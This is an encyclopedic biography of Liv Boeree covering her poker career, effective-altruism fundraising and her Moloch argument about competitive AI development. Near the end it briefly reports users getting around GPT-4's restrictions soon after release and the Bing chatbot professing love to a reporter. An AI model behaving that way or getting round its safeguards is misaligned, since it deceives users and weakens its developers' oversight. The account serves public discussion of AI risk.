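# Liv Boeree: from astrophysics and poker to commentary on AI risk

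## From a physics degree to poker titles, 2005–2017

Liv Boeree is a British science communicator and podcast host who studied physics, became a champion poker player, and now speaks mostly about competition and how it goes wrong. She features in discussions of artificial intelligence because she thinks the companies building it are stuck in a contest that rewards speed over care, and because she competed for a living for more than a decade. Her concern is AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Much of that concern is about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend.

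### The degree and the game show

Boeree grew up in Kent and graduated from the University of Manchester in 2005 with a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics. She told the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Liv Boeree*, a January 2024 episode of his podcast, that she had planned to go on to a master's and then a doctorate in astrophysics. (The transcript gives the year as 2023, but they discuss events of November 2023.) She also had student debt, so she started applying to television game shows. One was looking for contestants who had never played poker, and its loose premise was to find out which personality type learns the game best. The winner would get £100,000 and everyone else nothing.

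This was *Ultimatepoker.com Showdown*, which the British channel Five broadcast in autumn 2005. Three well-known professionals, Phil Hellmuth, Annie Duke and Dave Ulliott, coached the five contestants. Boeree did not win. *Liv Boeree* (McAdam, 2010), a profile and interview in the poker magazine Card Player, describes the hand that went wrong. Boeree made a straight (five cards in sequence) while four diamonds lay face up on the table. She had not realised that anyone holding a fifth diamond would have a flush (five cards of one suit), which beats a straight.

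In her conversation with Topol, Boeree describes the show as a "light bulb moment", after which she put physics on hold and never returned to it. McAdam, writing much nearer the time, reports that she had already decided against a research career when she applied to the show, and that afterwards she moved to London and worked as a mathematician at an advertising agency, playing in card rooms at night. Both accounts could be true, since a new graduate can plan a doctorate and have doubts about it. But the move from physics to poker took about two years, with the agency job in between. She turned professional in December 2007.

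### How a tournament works

Every player in a poker tournament pays the same entry fee, the buy-in, and starts with the same number of chips, which have no cash value. A player who loses all their chips is out. The organisers close tables as the field shrinks, and the last eight or nine players meet at a final table. Prizes depend on finishing order and rise steeply near the top. In each hand, two players make forced bets called blinds, which go up on a schedule, so waiting for good cards uses up more chips as the tournament goes on.

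Boeree's two biggest titles came in no-limit hold'em. Each player gets two private cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards, three together (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each of these steps. The best five-card hand wins at the end, unless everyone else has already folded (given up their cards). "No-limit" means that a player can bet all their chips at any point. A player with a bad hand can win a large pot by betting enough to make everyone else fold, and doesn't have to show the hand afterward.

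Her first success was at the Gutshot club in London, where she beat 125 players in a €5 tournament. Gutshot's television channel then hired her to present its coverage of the European Poker Tour (EPT), a series of big live tournaments, and the World Series of Poker (WSOP), the annual Las Vegas festival whose event winners each receive a gold bracelet. She got into bigger tournaments largely through satellites, cheap qualifiers in which the prize is a seat in an expensive event, and told McAdam that these were probably her speciality. In May 2008 she won the Ladbrokes European Ladies Championship, worth $30,000.

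Boeree found her first sponsor before she had any significant results. She told McAdam that this sponsor wanted a woman who was keen on poker and looked good on camera. She said her next sponsor, the online card room UltimateBet, signed her because she had started to win and was visibly working at the game.

### San Remo, April 2010

The EPT main event in San Remo, on the Italian Riviera, drew 1,240 players who each paid €5,000 to enter, then the largest field for a poker tournament in Europe. Chip counts in Card Player's same-day report, *Liv Boeree Wins EPT San Remo Main Event*, show that Boeree's win looked unlikely at several points. She began the final table fifth of eight, with 3.4 million of the roughly 37 million chips in play. Jakob Carlsson, a Swedish online player who specialised in two-player poker, had 13.5 million. With three players left, Carlsson had 25 million, Toni Pettersson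 6 million and Boeree 5.5 million.

Those three played on for about two hours. Then Boeree, who held a pair of threes, got a third three on the flop and bet all her chips. Pettersson called with a pair of kings and was knocked out, leaving Boeree with 23.2 million chips to Carlsson's 14 million. Carlsson briefly retook the lead. In the last hand, he put in all his remaining chips before the flop with an ace and a six against Boeree's pair of fives. The fives were only slightly favored to win, but none of the shared cards helped him.

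Boeree won €1.25 million, while Carlsson won €750,000 and the eighth-place player won €90,000. She was the third woman to win an EPT main event. Victoria Coren Mitchell was the first, in London in 2006, according to The Independent's report on Coren Mitchell's second title in 2014. Sandra Naujoks of Germany was the second, in Dortmund in 2009.

Boeree's San Remo win earned her 2,400 points in Card Player's ranking of the year's best players, according to the magazine's *Liv Boeree and David Williams Score Big in April* (2010). That lifted her to ninth place with 2,438 points, all but 38 of them from that win.

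### PokerStars, television and the awards

In September 2010 the online card room PokerStars, which sponsored the tour, signed her to its team of professionals. She stayed until 2019, when she left professional poker. GosuGamers' *Liv Boeree Profile* records her best online result, a win on 6 February 2011 in a PokerStars tournament with more than 4,700 players, for over $147,000. Her later live results included second place in the UK and Ireland Poker Tour's main event in Edinburgh in 2014 and third in a high-stakes event at EPT Barcelona in August 2015, for €391,000.

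She was on television for most of these years. From 2011 to 2013 she co-hosted Channel 4's weekly programme on the UK and Ireland Poker Tour. She also played in EPT broadcasts between 2010 and 2016, NBC's heads-up championship in 2011 and 2013, Channel 4's *Shark Cage* in 2014, and *Poker After Dark* in 2017, where she took first place. Part of the job was explaining the game to people who did not play it. After San Remo she told McAdam that she avoided jargon in interviews so that more people might take an interest. She also made a point of telling viewers to set aside only money they could afford to lose.

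The European Poker Awards named her "Europe's Leading Lady" for 2010 and Female Player of the Year for 2014, 2015 and 2016. The last three awards were based on points in the Global Poker Index, which ranks players on their tournament results. In 2010 she wanted to become one of the ten best players of all time, men included, and said that the American professional Vanessa Selbst was "miles above" her. Selbst later became the only woman to reach number one in the Global Poker Index. Boeree did not come close to that ranking. By 2017 her live winnings were a little over $3 million, about half of them from San Remo.

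### The 2017 bracelet

Boeree won her WSOP bracelet in June 2017 with Igor Kurganov, another poker professional, in the first running of a $10,000 tag-team event. Teams of two to four players shared one stack of chips. Players could swap with a teammate except while playing a hand, and each had to play at least one full round of blinds or the team would be disqualified. There were no breaks because anyone who needed one could tag out. The pair beat 101 other teams and shared $273,964.

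Card Player's *Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov Win 2017 World Series of Poker $10,000* (2017) notes that Kurganov, who had won more than $12 million in earlier tournaments, played most of the hands on the final day, including the last one, against Ankush Mandavia. Both men had the same straight until the river, when a king gave Kurganov a higher one. The bracelet is therefore weaker evidence of what Boeree could do alone than San Remo, where she played for six days without a partner.

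Biographies often call her the only woman with both an EPT title and a WSOP bracelet. This still appears to be true in early December 2026, if "title" means a main event and not one of the dozens of side events at an EPT festival. The women with the most bracelets, according to Card Player (2026), are Kristen Foxen with six and Selbst, Barbara Enright and Nani Dollison with three each, and none of the four has won an EPT main event. Coren Mitchell and Naujoks have won one but have no bracelet. Maria Lampropulos of Argentina is in the same position if the tour's January 2018 stop in the Bahamas counts. The distinction depends on how few women have ever won an EPT main event.

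### What she says poker taught her

Boeree places poker between roulette, which is all luck, and chess, which is nearly all skill. The dealer shuffles before every hand, so the result of a single hand often doesn't match the quality of the decision. Over many hands the luck tends to even out and the better player pulls ahead, which is why people can play professionally. Boeree told Topol that players have to learn to estimate how likely something is and act on that estimate, without treating one result as proof that the decision was right.

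A second habit is to consider several explanations at once. In her example, an opponent makes a huge bet just after an ace appears. He may have an ace, or he may want her to think he does. The player has to weigh everything the opponent has done so far under each explanation, with as little bias as possible, and will still never be certain.

Boeree once played this situation from the other side, and described the hand to McAdam. She and Carlsson were the last two players at San Remo, and she held a king and a nine. Shaun Deeb and Allie Prescott, two players advising her by phone from Las Vegas, had told her to vary her play by occasionally just calling his opening raise, then betting first if the flop looked harmless. She did this on a flop of jack, five and four, and bet again on the turn. Carlsson called both times, the second time with some hesitation. She reasoned that he would probably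 have raised the turn with a lone ace, so he most likely had a middling pair or a weak jack. The river was an ace, which didn't help her but was a card she could plausibly have held. She bet 3.5 million chips, and Carlsson folded a jack and a ten, much as she had guessed.

The last habit concerns how often to bluff. If a player bets only with good hands, opponents soon notice and fold, but if the player bluffs constantly, they call. Boeree told Topol that the key is the right ratio between bluffs and "value bets", the bets a player makes with a strong hand. She did not give numbers, so the following example is the writer's illustration.

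Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot after the river. One player bets 100, and the other has a hand that beats any bluff and loses to any value bet. Calling risks 100 to win 200, the original pot plus the bet. If one bet in three is a bluff, the caller wins 200 once and loses 100 twice over three calls, and so breaks even and is indifferent between calling and folding. The bettor makes an average of 100 per bet whether the opponent calls or folds, so the opponent can't exploit this strategy. If half the bets are bluffs, each call earns the caller 50 on average. In general, for a pot P and a bet B, the share of bluffs that leaves the caller indifferent is B/(P + 2B), so smaller bets allow a smaller share of bluffs.

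At San Remo the pot before the last bet was about 6.1 million. Boeree remembered betting almost the full pot, but her bet of 3.5 million was a little over half. The formula gives a bluffing share of about 27 per cent for that bet, and her bluff needed to work a bit more than a third of the time to break even. Nothing suggests that she calculated this at the table. She called the play "slightly kamikaze" and based it on a reading of one man's hesitation, whereas the ratio protects a player who has no such reading. The contrast fits her account of how the game changed. It ran on street smarts and intuition when she started, then became far more technical as online poker let players store every hand and build software to analyse them.

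It is unclear whether physics prepared Boeree for poker. In 2010 she credited science exams with teaching her to perform under pressure. She told Topol only that she had always wondered whether the degree helped. She pointed out that many top players have scientific backgrounds, though that could just as easily be because the same people like science and poker.

She is surer about the temperament the game demands. Poker is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. As a group, the players do slightly worse than break even because the organisers take a cut. The 102 tag teams of 2017 paid in $1.02 million, and Card Player (2017) put the prize pool at $958,800. Boeree told Topol that winning at poker takes a cutthroat attitude "almost bordering on psychopathic". She thinks that attitude is useful in a game with clear boundaries, where everyone has chosen to play and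 little harm reaches anyone else. She had it herself in her early twenties, and years later she was alarmed to recognise it in the head of a technology company talking about a rival in AI.

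## Charity fundraising, first warnings about AI and leaving poker, 2014–2020

A few years after San Remo, Boeree and some fellow professionals started asking each other at tournaments what they were contributing to the world. Goldstein (2014) reported for NPR, in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*, that Boeree didn't want people to remember her only as someone who was good at a game and made money for herself.

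Mutual friends introduced Boeree to Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher who was looking for people who would donate according to charity rankings. Many people found the rankings cold, but Mannino thought poker players might not mind. Boeree had dinner with him in Switzerland and came away "completely sold". In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she also credited Stefan Huber, who was already playing poker to donate much of his winnings.

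### Effective altruism and triage

Mannino was a proponent of effective altruism, a set of ideas and a community devoted to using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited resources. Boeree compares it to triage. A doctor with a full waiting room can't treat everyone at once, so they have to treat patients in the order that saves the most lives. Donors face a similar choice, because money they give to one charity can't go to another.

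The comparison matters only if some charities do far more good than others. Boeree gave figures for this in July 2018 on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape. She said that around $7,000 could save a life in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, while the US government would spend up to about $1 million to save one at home. The first figure is a charity's typical cost and the second is the most a government will pay, so they aren't quite comparable, but the gap is so large that this hardly affects her point. She then asked whether anyone who values American lives more would press a button that killed 100 Malawians to save one random American. Someone could refuse simply because killing is worse than failing to help, but people answering the question still have to say how much more they think one life is worth than another.

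In the short Big Think video *To be a better philanthropist, think like a poker player*, Boeree proposed judging a charity by whether others neglect the problem it addresses, how many people each dollar helps, whether anyone can measure the results, and whether the charity is open about its work.

Carroll told her that he was not a utilitarian (someone who judges actions only by the total well-being they produce) but still thought effective altruism was a useful nudge. Boeree thought it was fine to enjoy giving, because enjoyment keeps people motivated, but she worried that people acting on feeling alone favour strangers in their own town over strangers 100 miles away.

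### Raising for Effective Giving

Boeree started the charity Raising for Effective Giving (REG) in 2014 with three other poker players, Kurganov, Huber and Phil Gruissem, and a group of Swiss effective altruists. EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* lists the four players as founders. The name is a poker pun. REG asked players to give at least 2 per cent of their winnings, and those who agreed could wear its patch at the table. Martin Jacobson wore one when he won the World Series main event that year, which committed him to donating hundreds of thousands of dollars.

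Boeree told Carroll that the 2 per cent applied to gross winnings, so it could be a much larger share of a player's profit. For example, a player who collected $500,000 in prizes over a year after paying $400,000 in entry fees would donate $10,000, or a tenth of the profit. Some members kept to this arrangement, but most came to donate a share when they had a big win, since months of losses often follow. *Raising for Effective Giving*, an encyclopedia article about the charity, lists 87 members. According to Goldstein, Boeree had no winnings to donate in the months after the launch.

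REG relied on GiveWell, an American organisation that researches which charities do the most good per dollar, to choose charities that help people now. GiveWell's top recommendations usually included the Against Malaria Foundation (which pays for bed nets), a deworming programme and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. REG also raised money for groups opposing factory farming and for research into catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity.

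That research does not fit Boeree's four tests well. It is neglected, but nobody can count the catastrophes it has prevented. She acknowledged some of this when she told Big Think that REG's charities were either highly effective or "projected to be" so. She argued for the research using expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. She told Carroll that even a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe matters a great deal when perhaps 100 billion people will live during the next century. That population figure is much too high. At recent birth rates, a little over 20 billion people would be alive at some point in the century, though 0.1 per cent of 20 billion is still 20 million.

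In *The poker pro who wants to save the world*, a HuffPost profile, Zhang (2016) reports Boeree's view that donors should give all their money to the charity with the highest expected impact. Professional poker players avoid staking everything on one tournament, even a favorable one, because if they go broke they can't play the next. Boeree thought donors had no such reason to spread their money. REG itself supported about eight charities, which let donors with different priorities each pick their own.

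### What it raised

REG had raised just over $2 million after two and a half years. Boeree put the total at more than $6 million in July 2018, and by July 2020 REG reported over $14 million. Much of the increase came from the Double Up Drive of December 2018, a campaign in which a few donors offered to match what others gave.

REG's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, tried to estimate how much of this money people would have given anyway. Its *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* puts the drive's donations at $5.44 million, half of it from the matching donors. The foundation credited REG with all of that half, because those donors had learned about effective altruism through REG. It credited REG with only about $530,000 of the other half, because the charities had also advertised the drive and many of their supporters would have donated anyway.

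The foundation's figures for all of 2018 imply that REG raised about $5.2 million that would not otherwise have gone to charity, at a cost of $68,505. That cost excludes what REG's staff could have earned and donated in other jobs, which the foundation put at another $150,000. Including that amount, REG still raised more than $20 for each dollar of cost. The foundation was estimating its own success, though it explained its method and discounted a good deal. The $14 million total may not include the same discount, so it is safer to read it as money that passed through REG's campaigns than as money given because of them. It is also hard to say how much of it Boeree was responsible for. By 2018 REG had mostly stopped looking for new donors and was concentrating on its most important existing ones.

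In 2017 Boeree joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. In 2020 she became an ambassador for Longview Philanthropy, which advises very wealthy donors on reducing global catastrophic risks. REG had supported research on these risks alongside malaria nets and animal charities, but Longview focused mainly on the risks.

### When she began to worry about AI

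March 2017 is a safer date than 2015 for Boeree's first public warning specifically about AI. Biographies usually say she has raised concerns about AI since 2015, but the evidence for that year is thin, because the two articles cited in support were published later. Zhang's profile, from November 2016, is mainly about REG and charitable giving, though in it Boeree also advises readers to think about the long-term impact of their careers. The other article, published on the poker site PokerStrategy in March 2017, is headlined *Liv Boeree on the dangers of Artificial Intelligence*.

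She may well have been concerned earlier. In August 2015 she spoke at the Effective Altruism Global conference, which Google hosted that year. REG was already funding work on AI alignment. An early 2016 newsletter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, calls REG "a major fundraiser" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that studies how to keep AI safe once it is smarter than people. In *My Cause Selection*, Michael Dickens made REG one of three finalists for his donations, partly because a dollar given to REG could bring more than a dollar to MIRI.

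Boeree probably came to AI through effective altruism, but this is an inference from dates and donations. She credits Mannino and Huber with persuading her about giving. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's survival, probably influenced her too. She wrote about its work in 2018. By 2022 she was also using an argument from its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) would not necessarily be wise or have the right goals.

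In August 2022 Boeree remembered DeepMind as the only company trying to build such systems ten years earlier. She thought that had been fine, and that the trouble started when competitors arrived. This is hindsight, and may describe her view in 2022 better than her view in 2015.

### Extinction and empty skies

Her fullest statement on humanity's future from these years is about extinction in general. She told Carroll there was a real risk of it by 2100, with estimates ranging from 2 to 20 per cent. The conversation grew out of her Vox article that summer about *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper from the Future of Humanity Institute. The paradox is that nobody has seen any sign of aliens, even though the universe is old and has a huge number of planets.

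People usually approach this with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the number of planets and the fraction of them on which life begins. Nobody knows that last fraction, even roughly. Boeree said that the uncertainty covers 200 orders of magnitude, so a single best guess hides most of the range. As an invented example, suppose there are 10²² planets, and the chance of life starting on each is either one in a million or one in 10⁴⁰, with even odds. On average there would be 5 × 10¹⁵ planets with life, but there would also be a 50 per cent chance of none.

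The paper uses the whole range of possible values in this way and treats the silence so far as further evidence. Boeree summarises the result as about a 75 per cent chance that humans are the only intelligent civilisation in the galaxy, and about an even chance that they are the only one in the observable universe.

She concluded that people have a greater responsibility not to destroy themselves. Carroll wasn't sure that this followed. He would not want humans to go extinct even if there were 100 million other civilisations, so being alone might make the loss more poignant without changing what anyone should do. Boeree also made an argument that does not depend on aliens. Neither she nor Carroll believes in objective moral facts, and she argued that people who are unsure what matters should at least keep their options open, which means avoiding extinction.

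### Television, talks and articles

By then Boeree was spending much of her time explaining science to general audiences. She appeared in the Discovery Channel's *The Mind Control Freaks*. Some biographies date the programme to 2015–2016, but PokerNews reported on her part in March 2014, so the later years may refer to repeats or broadcasts abroad. She also presented *MindGamers* for Red Bull TV in 2017 and *Weird Earth* for the Weather Channel.

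In February 2018 she gave a talk at TEDxManchester on the benefits of thinking in probabilities. Soon afterwards she spoke at TED's main conference in Vancouver about three lessons on decision-making from poker. She gave Carroll an example of putting numbers on a judgment. A player's game-theory strategy may be to call a certain bet 40 per cent of the time. If the player has some evidence that this opponent rarely bluffs, they might go down to 35 per cent, depending on how much they trust the evidence. The exact figure matters less than having a starting point and adjusting it by a sensible amount.

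A second Vox article, in November 2018, was about Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century priest whose work provided a rule for this kind of updating. She also wrote for Vice about a pattern in the prime numbers, and argued in The Independent that schools should teach rational thinking. In June 2020 Nature published her review of a book by the psychologist and poker player Maria Konnikova, and described her as a "science communicator and former professional poker player". The University of Hull gave her an honorary doctorate of science in January 2023 for her work in science education and outreach.

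### Leaving poker

Boeree announced on Twitter in November 2019 that she had left PokerStars after nine years and would quit professional poker. Some biographies, including TVmaze's, wrongly date her retirement to 2018. In July of that year, she told Carroll that she had just come from the World Series of Poker. The mistake may come from biographies like Big Think's, which says she retired "soon after" the TED talk to do more speaking and television.

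It isn't clear how far the timing was her choice. According to Card Player, PokerStars terminated her contract and Kurganov's after years of shrinking its team of professionals, and had begun to favour players who stream their games online. But losing a sponsor doesn't have to end a player's career. PokerStars had also dropped Daniel Negreanu that May, and he signed with a rival in the same month that Boeree quit.

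In *Liv Boeree, Poker and Life*, a July 2022 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, Boeree said she left poker because the game had changed and she was getting restless after 12 years. The main change was the solver, a program that works out how often a player should bet, call or fold in a given situation so that no opponent can exploit them. When she used one in about 2016, a single situation took hours to run. Top players had to memorise more and more of the results, and each extra hour of study helped them less. Two players who followed a solver perfectly would break even against each other in the long run. Boeree would have had to work harder every year for a share of what she called a "shrinking pot of money". She said she no longer recommended poker as a profession but still thought people should learn to play.

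## The Moloch argument about the AI race, 2021–2024

After leaving poker, a zero-sum game, Boeree turned to what she calls Moloch traps, known more formally as multipolar traps. In these contests, each competitor follows its own incentives and all of them end up worse off. Boeree often explains the idea with a stadium where everyone is sitting down. A few people near the front stand up to see better, so the people behind them have to stand too, and soon the whole crowd is standing. Nobody has a better view than before, everyone's legs get tired, and it is too noisy for them all to agree to sit down again.

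### Where the idea comes from

Boeree took the name from Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander, an American psychiatrist, starts from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed children, and in the poem he stands for much that is cruel in modern civilisation. Alexander argues that incentives are enough to keep a system going even if everyone in it hates it. When people compete for one thing, some get ahead by giving up something else they value, and the rest have to copy them or drop out. Eventually they all stand about where they did before relative to each other, but they have lost what they gave up.

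One of his fourteen examples is a fish-farming story from one of his earlier essays. A thousand companies each run an identical farm on the same lake. Each would make $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, none makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, every farm makes $700. Then one owner switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. The other owners face the same choice and do the same, until they are all back to making nothing.

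Alexander thinks four things have kept such races from destroying everything people care about: spare resources, physical limits, markets and elections that partly reward giving people what they want, and coordination through laws and customs. He expects technology to weaken the first three and to advance faster than coordination can keep up. In his view, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be the worst trap, but one that shared human values could end the competition permanently.

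The blog Nintil replied that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, and that the outlook would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. Boeree is closer to this view than her use of the demon Moloch suggests. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), she told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that people are by nature more cooperative than selfish. Early tribes punished or threw out members who took more than their share, and she thinks gossip may have evolved because it helped people identify them.

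She also made the idea more personal. Alexander focuses mostly on systems that leave their members no choice, and Boeree adds the mindset of the few people self-interested enough to make the bad trade first. In her version of the legend, a cult sacrificed its children to Moloch in return for victory in war. That bargain appears in Alexander's essay but not in the biblical passages about Moloch. She dressed up as Moloch for her films because she thinks people rally more easily against a villain with a face than against an abstract problem.

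### From beauty filters to AI

Her first film on the subject, *Moloch: The Beauty Wars*, is about the photo filters that smooth and reshape faces on Instagram. Boeree told Hear This Idea that when she was trying to build a following there, she found that filtered pictures got more likes. After seeing the filtered version of a photo she had loved, she no longer liked the original. Other influencers told her that the filters made them feel terrible too, but anyone who stopped using them while others continued would fall behind.

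This trap was fairly easy to escape. Boeree gained followers when she made a point of refusing the filters, and she told Greenberg that some traps are much harder to escape than others. An influencer can opt out more easily than a country whose enemy has 100 nuclear weapons.

Her second film, *The Media Wars*, applies the argument to news outlets, which compete for attention with headlines that make people angry. *The Beauty Wars* had come out by the autumn of 2022 and *The Media Wars* by 30 March 2023. On that date, Boeree listed both as further viewing in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* (Boeree, 2023), a conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger about AI and the economic system.

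AI took up more of her interviews over the same months. In August 2022, she told the podcaster Lex Fridman that she was still trying to understand the Moloch material well enough to teach it. Fridman's chapter list has about 41 minutes on Moloch and beauty and only ten on AI. Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), released on 16 March, two days after OpenAI's GPT-4 model, moves from filters and scientific citations to AI in its last two chapters. A week later the institute published a second interview, *Liv Boeree on Poker, GPT-4, and the Future of AI* (2023), with a chapter on the risks of an AI arms race. She also continued to discuss the earlier subjects, as in TRIGGERnometry's *How the Media Broke the World* (2023), released that December.

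By then she was describing Moloch as "arguably" the source of the world's biggest problems, including climate change, deforestation and the AI race. This goes too far, since she agreed with Greenberg that the idea doesn't cover people who simply enjoy hurting others, and malaria, which her own charity raised money to fight, is hard to describe as a race. But the idea does fit cases where decent people compete and produce a result none of them wanted.

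Boeree separates healthy from unhealthy competition by asking whether each player's reward lines up with the good of the whole. She considers the Olympics mostly healthy because the world enjoys them, even though the number of medals is fixed, but doping shows how a good contest can go wrong. If a runner thinks each of 30 opponents has an independent 5 per cent chance of doping, the probability that at least one is doping is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent, and the runner can easily justify doping in return. Boeree concludes that such traps get worse when players can't see what others are doing, when the prize is large and the penalty small, when nobody is in charge, and when there are many players. The AI race of 2023 had most of these features.

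Boeree also had a worry about AI that doesn't depend on a race between laboratories. On Hear This Idea, she described AI as a tool for reaching almost any goal faster, including the goals of industries that already profit at other people's expense. A company that sells alcohol, for example, could use it to sell more alcohol. The host asked why companies, which also pursue a narrow goal with more power than any individual, hadn't already ruined the world. Boeree said they might still do so, given another 50 years, and thought regulation had probably held them back. They also discussed whether human slowness and office politics limit companies in ways that wouldn't apply to groups of AI systems.

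### The TED talk

Boeree combined these arguments in a talk at a TED conference on AI in October 2023. TED released the video on 9 November as *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (2023).

The talk starts with competition that works, such as carmakers trying to build the safest car, then moves on to harmful competition, with the filters and the news as examples. Plastic pollution and deforestation are larger examples. Boeree then tells the story of Moloch and turns to AI, where companies are racing for computing power, funding and talented staff. They may cut anything that slows them down, including safety testing.

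As an example of the attitude that worries her, Boeree quoted Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, without naming him. He was speaking about Google in February 2023, as Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its own search engine, and his remark ended "I want people to know we made them dance". Topol prints the quotation beside his interview with Boeree. It reminded her of herself as a young poker player.

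Her argument doesn't depend on Nadella's character, however. A chief executive might sincerely believe that their own team can build powerful AI safely. If they go slowly, a less careful team may release its system first, so going faster seems responsible. Their rivals can reason the same way. Investors who want quick returns add to the pressure, whatever the company's founding mission.

Boeree then points out that people have escaped such traps before. Her examples in the talk are saving the ozone layer and reducing nuclear weapons. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer, even though they were cheap and worked well. She says the number of nuclear weapons fell from a peak of about 60,000 to between 12,000 and 13,000 in 2023. In interviews she adds the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which twelve countries agreed to use the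 continent only for peaceful purposes.

These precedents show that countries can restrain themselves, but they don't match the AI race very well. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. Nobody was making much money from Antarctica in 1959. The big cuts in nuclear weapons came as the Cold War was ending, when both sides had less reason to want them. Boeree goes on to say in the talk that smart regulation may help with AI, but that the players already in the game have the most influence. Her own examples suggest the opposite, since in each case governments made binding agreements with other governments. She made a stronger case for regulation to Hear This Idea, calling it the best method so far for limiting the harm that companies do to outsiders.

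Boeree ends the talk by asking AI leaders to give up some individual success for the common good and to turn the race into a race to the top, in which companies could compete over who has the strictest security criteria or who gives the most computing power to alignment research. She finishes by telling the audience to blame the game, not the players.

### Two developers

Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for feedback. One commenter, who works on AI alignment and game theory, approved of nearly all of it but found the part about leaders speculative. The talk gave the impression that leaders' willingness to stop playing Moloch's game matters most. The commenter thought willingness alone might achieve nothing, for instance because a leader who slowed down would be fired, and that it matters more how free leaders are to slow down and what they would lose by doing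 so.

A small example, the writer's and not Boeree's, helps to test this. Two developers each choose between caution and haste without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better for the developer.

| Choices | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3 each | 4 each |
| One rushes, the other is cautious | 4 to the one who rushes, 1 to the other | 3 to the one who rushes, 1 to the other |
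| Both rush | 2 each | 2 each |

In the first version, a developer whose rival is cautious gets 4 points by rushing and 3 by being cautious. If the rival rushes, the developer gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being cautious. Rushing is better by one point either way, so both rush and get 2, although both would get 3 if both were cautious. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer certain that its rival will be cautious does better by rushing.

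The commenter is right about this version. A leader who alone chooses caution gets 1, and investors can see that a different leader would have got 2. Boeree in effect conceded the point in January 2024, when she told Topol that even "perfectly enlightened" leaders would still be stuck in the trap. She wanted people to tackle both the leaders' mindset and the incentives.

Willingness could still matter if it means that leaders care what happens to the other side. In the first version, caution and haste score the same if each leader adds half of the rival's score to their own, and caution scores higher if they add more than half. If Nintil's 5 per cent means adding 5 per cent of the rival's score, it is far too little to favour caution in this version. A leader who cared enough would also need a board and investors willing to accept the lower score.

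The second version changes the payoffs. Against a cautious rival, a developer now gets 4 for caution and 3 for rushing, so neither has a reason to rush once both are cautious. If the rival rushes, rushing is still better, by 2 to 1. Mutual caution and mutual rushing are therefore both stable, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. If p is the probability that the rival is cautious, caution is worth 1 + 3p on average and rushing is worth 2 + p, so caution is better when p is more than one half.

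Boeree's race to the top, a contest over safety standards, makes most sense as a proposal to move from the first version to the second. That would require someone, such as customers, courts or a regulator, to reward the safer company or punish the reckless one.

In the second version, knowing what a rival is doing also becomes useful. Boeree told Greenberg she was excited about zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related techniques in nuclear disarmament, so that inspectors could confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. A similar check might let each AI developer confirm that the other was following a safety rule without seeing its trade secrets. Boeree said she was no expert on the method and didn't explain how it would apply to AI.

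### The disagreement with LeCun and Ng

The argument assumes that rushing is dangerous. Boeree told Topol that if powerful AI were trivially easy to align, she would want more competition, because it would bring the benefits sooner. In that case, the two developers in the example would do at least as well if both rushed as if both were cautious, and there would be no trap. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, don't share her fear that people could lose control of such systems. Game theory can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how hard alignment is.

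Boeree hopes they are right but hasn't found their arguments compelling. She appeals to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take a risk that could harm others. The people whose lives would be at stake have no say in the decision, so even if the chance of disaster is very small, she wants nearly airtight proof that the systems will do what their makers intend. The principle gives clearer guidance on who must provide the evidence than on how much delay is worth accepting. Delaying AI would also delay the cures it produces for diseases, and Boeree didn't try to weigh that harm.

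Boeree cited GPT-4 as evidence that AI is difficult to control. She said OpenAI had tested it for six months, yet within three days of its release users had found ways around its restrictions and it was on the front page of the New York Times. She may have been combining two events. The newspaper's front-page story, in February 2023, was about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and told a reporter that it loved him. OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name a month later. The mix-up would not weaken her argument much, since the Bing chatbot was the product with which Nadella had hoped to make Google dance.

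Boeree also worried that people might misuse models that worked as intended. A web search for how to build a bomb doesn't return a full recipe, so someone who wants to build one still needs to learn some chemistry. She feared that language models would lower that barrier for people who want to kill on a large scale, for example by helping them find the DNA synthesis companies with the weakest checks on orders. By her account, LeCun and Ng had no good answer and resorted to saying that information should be free.

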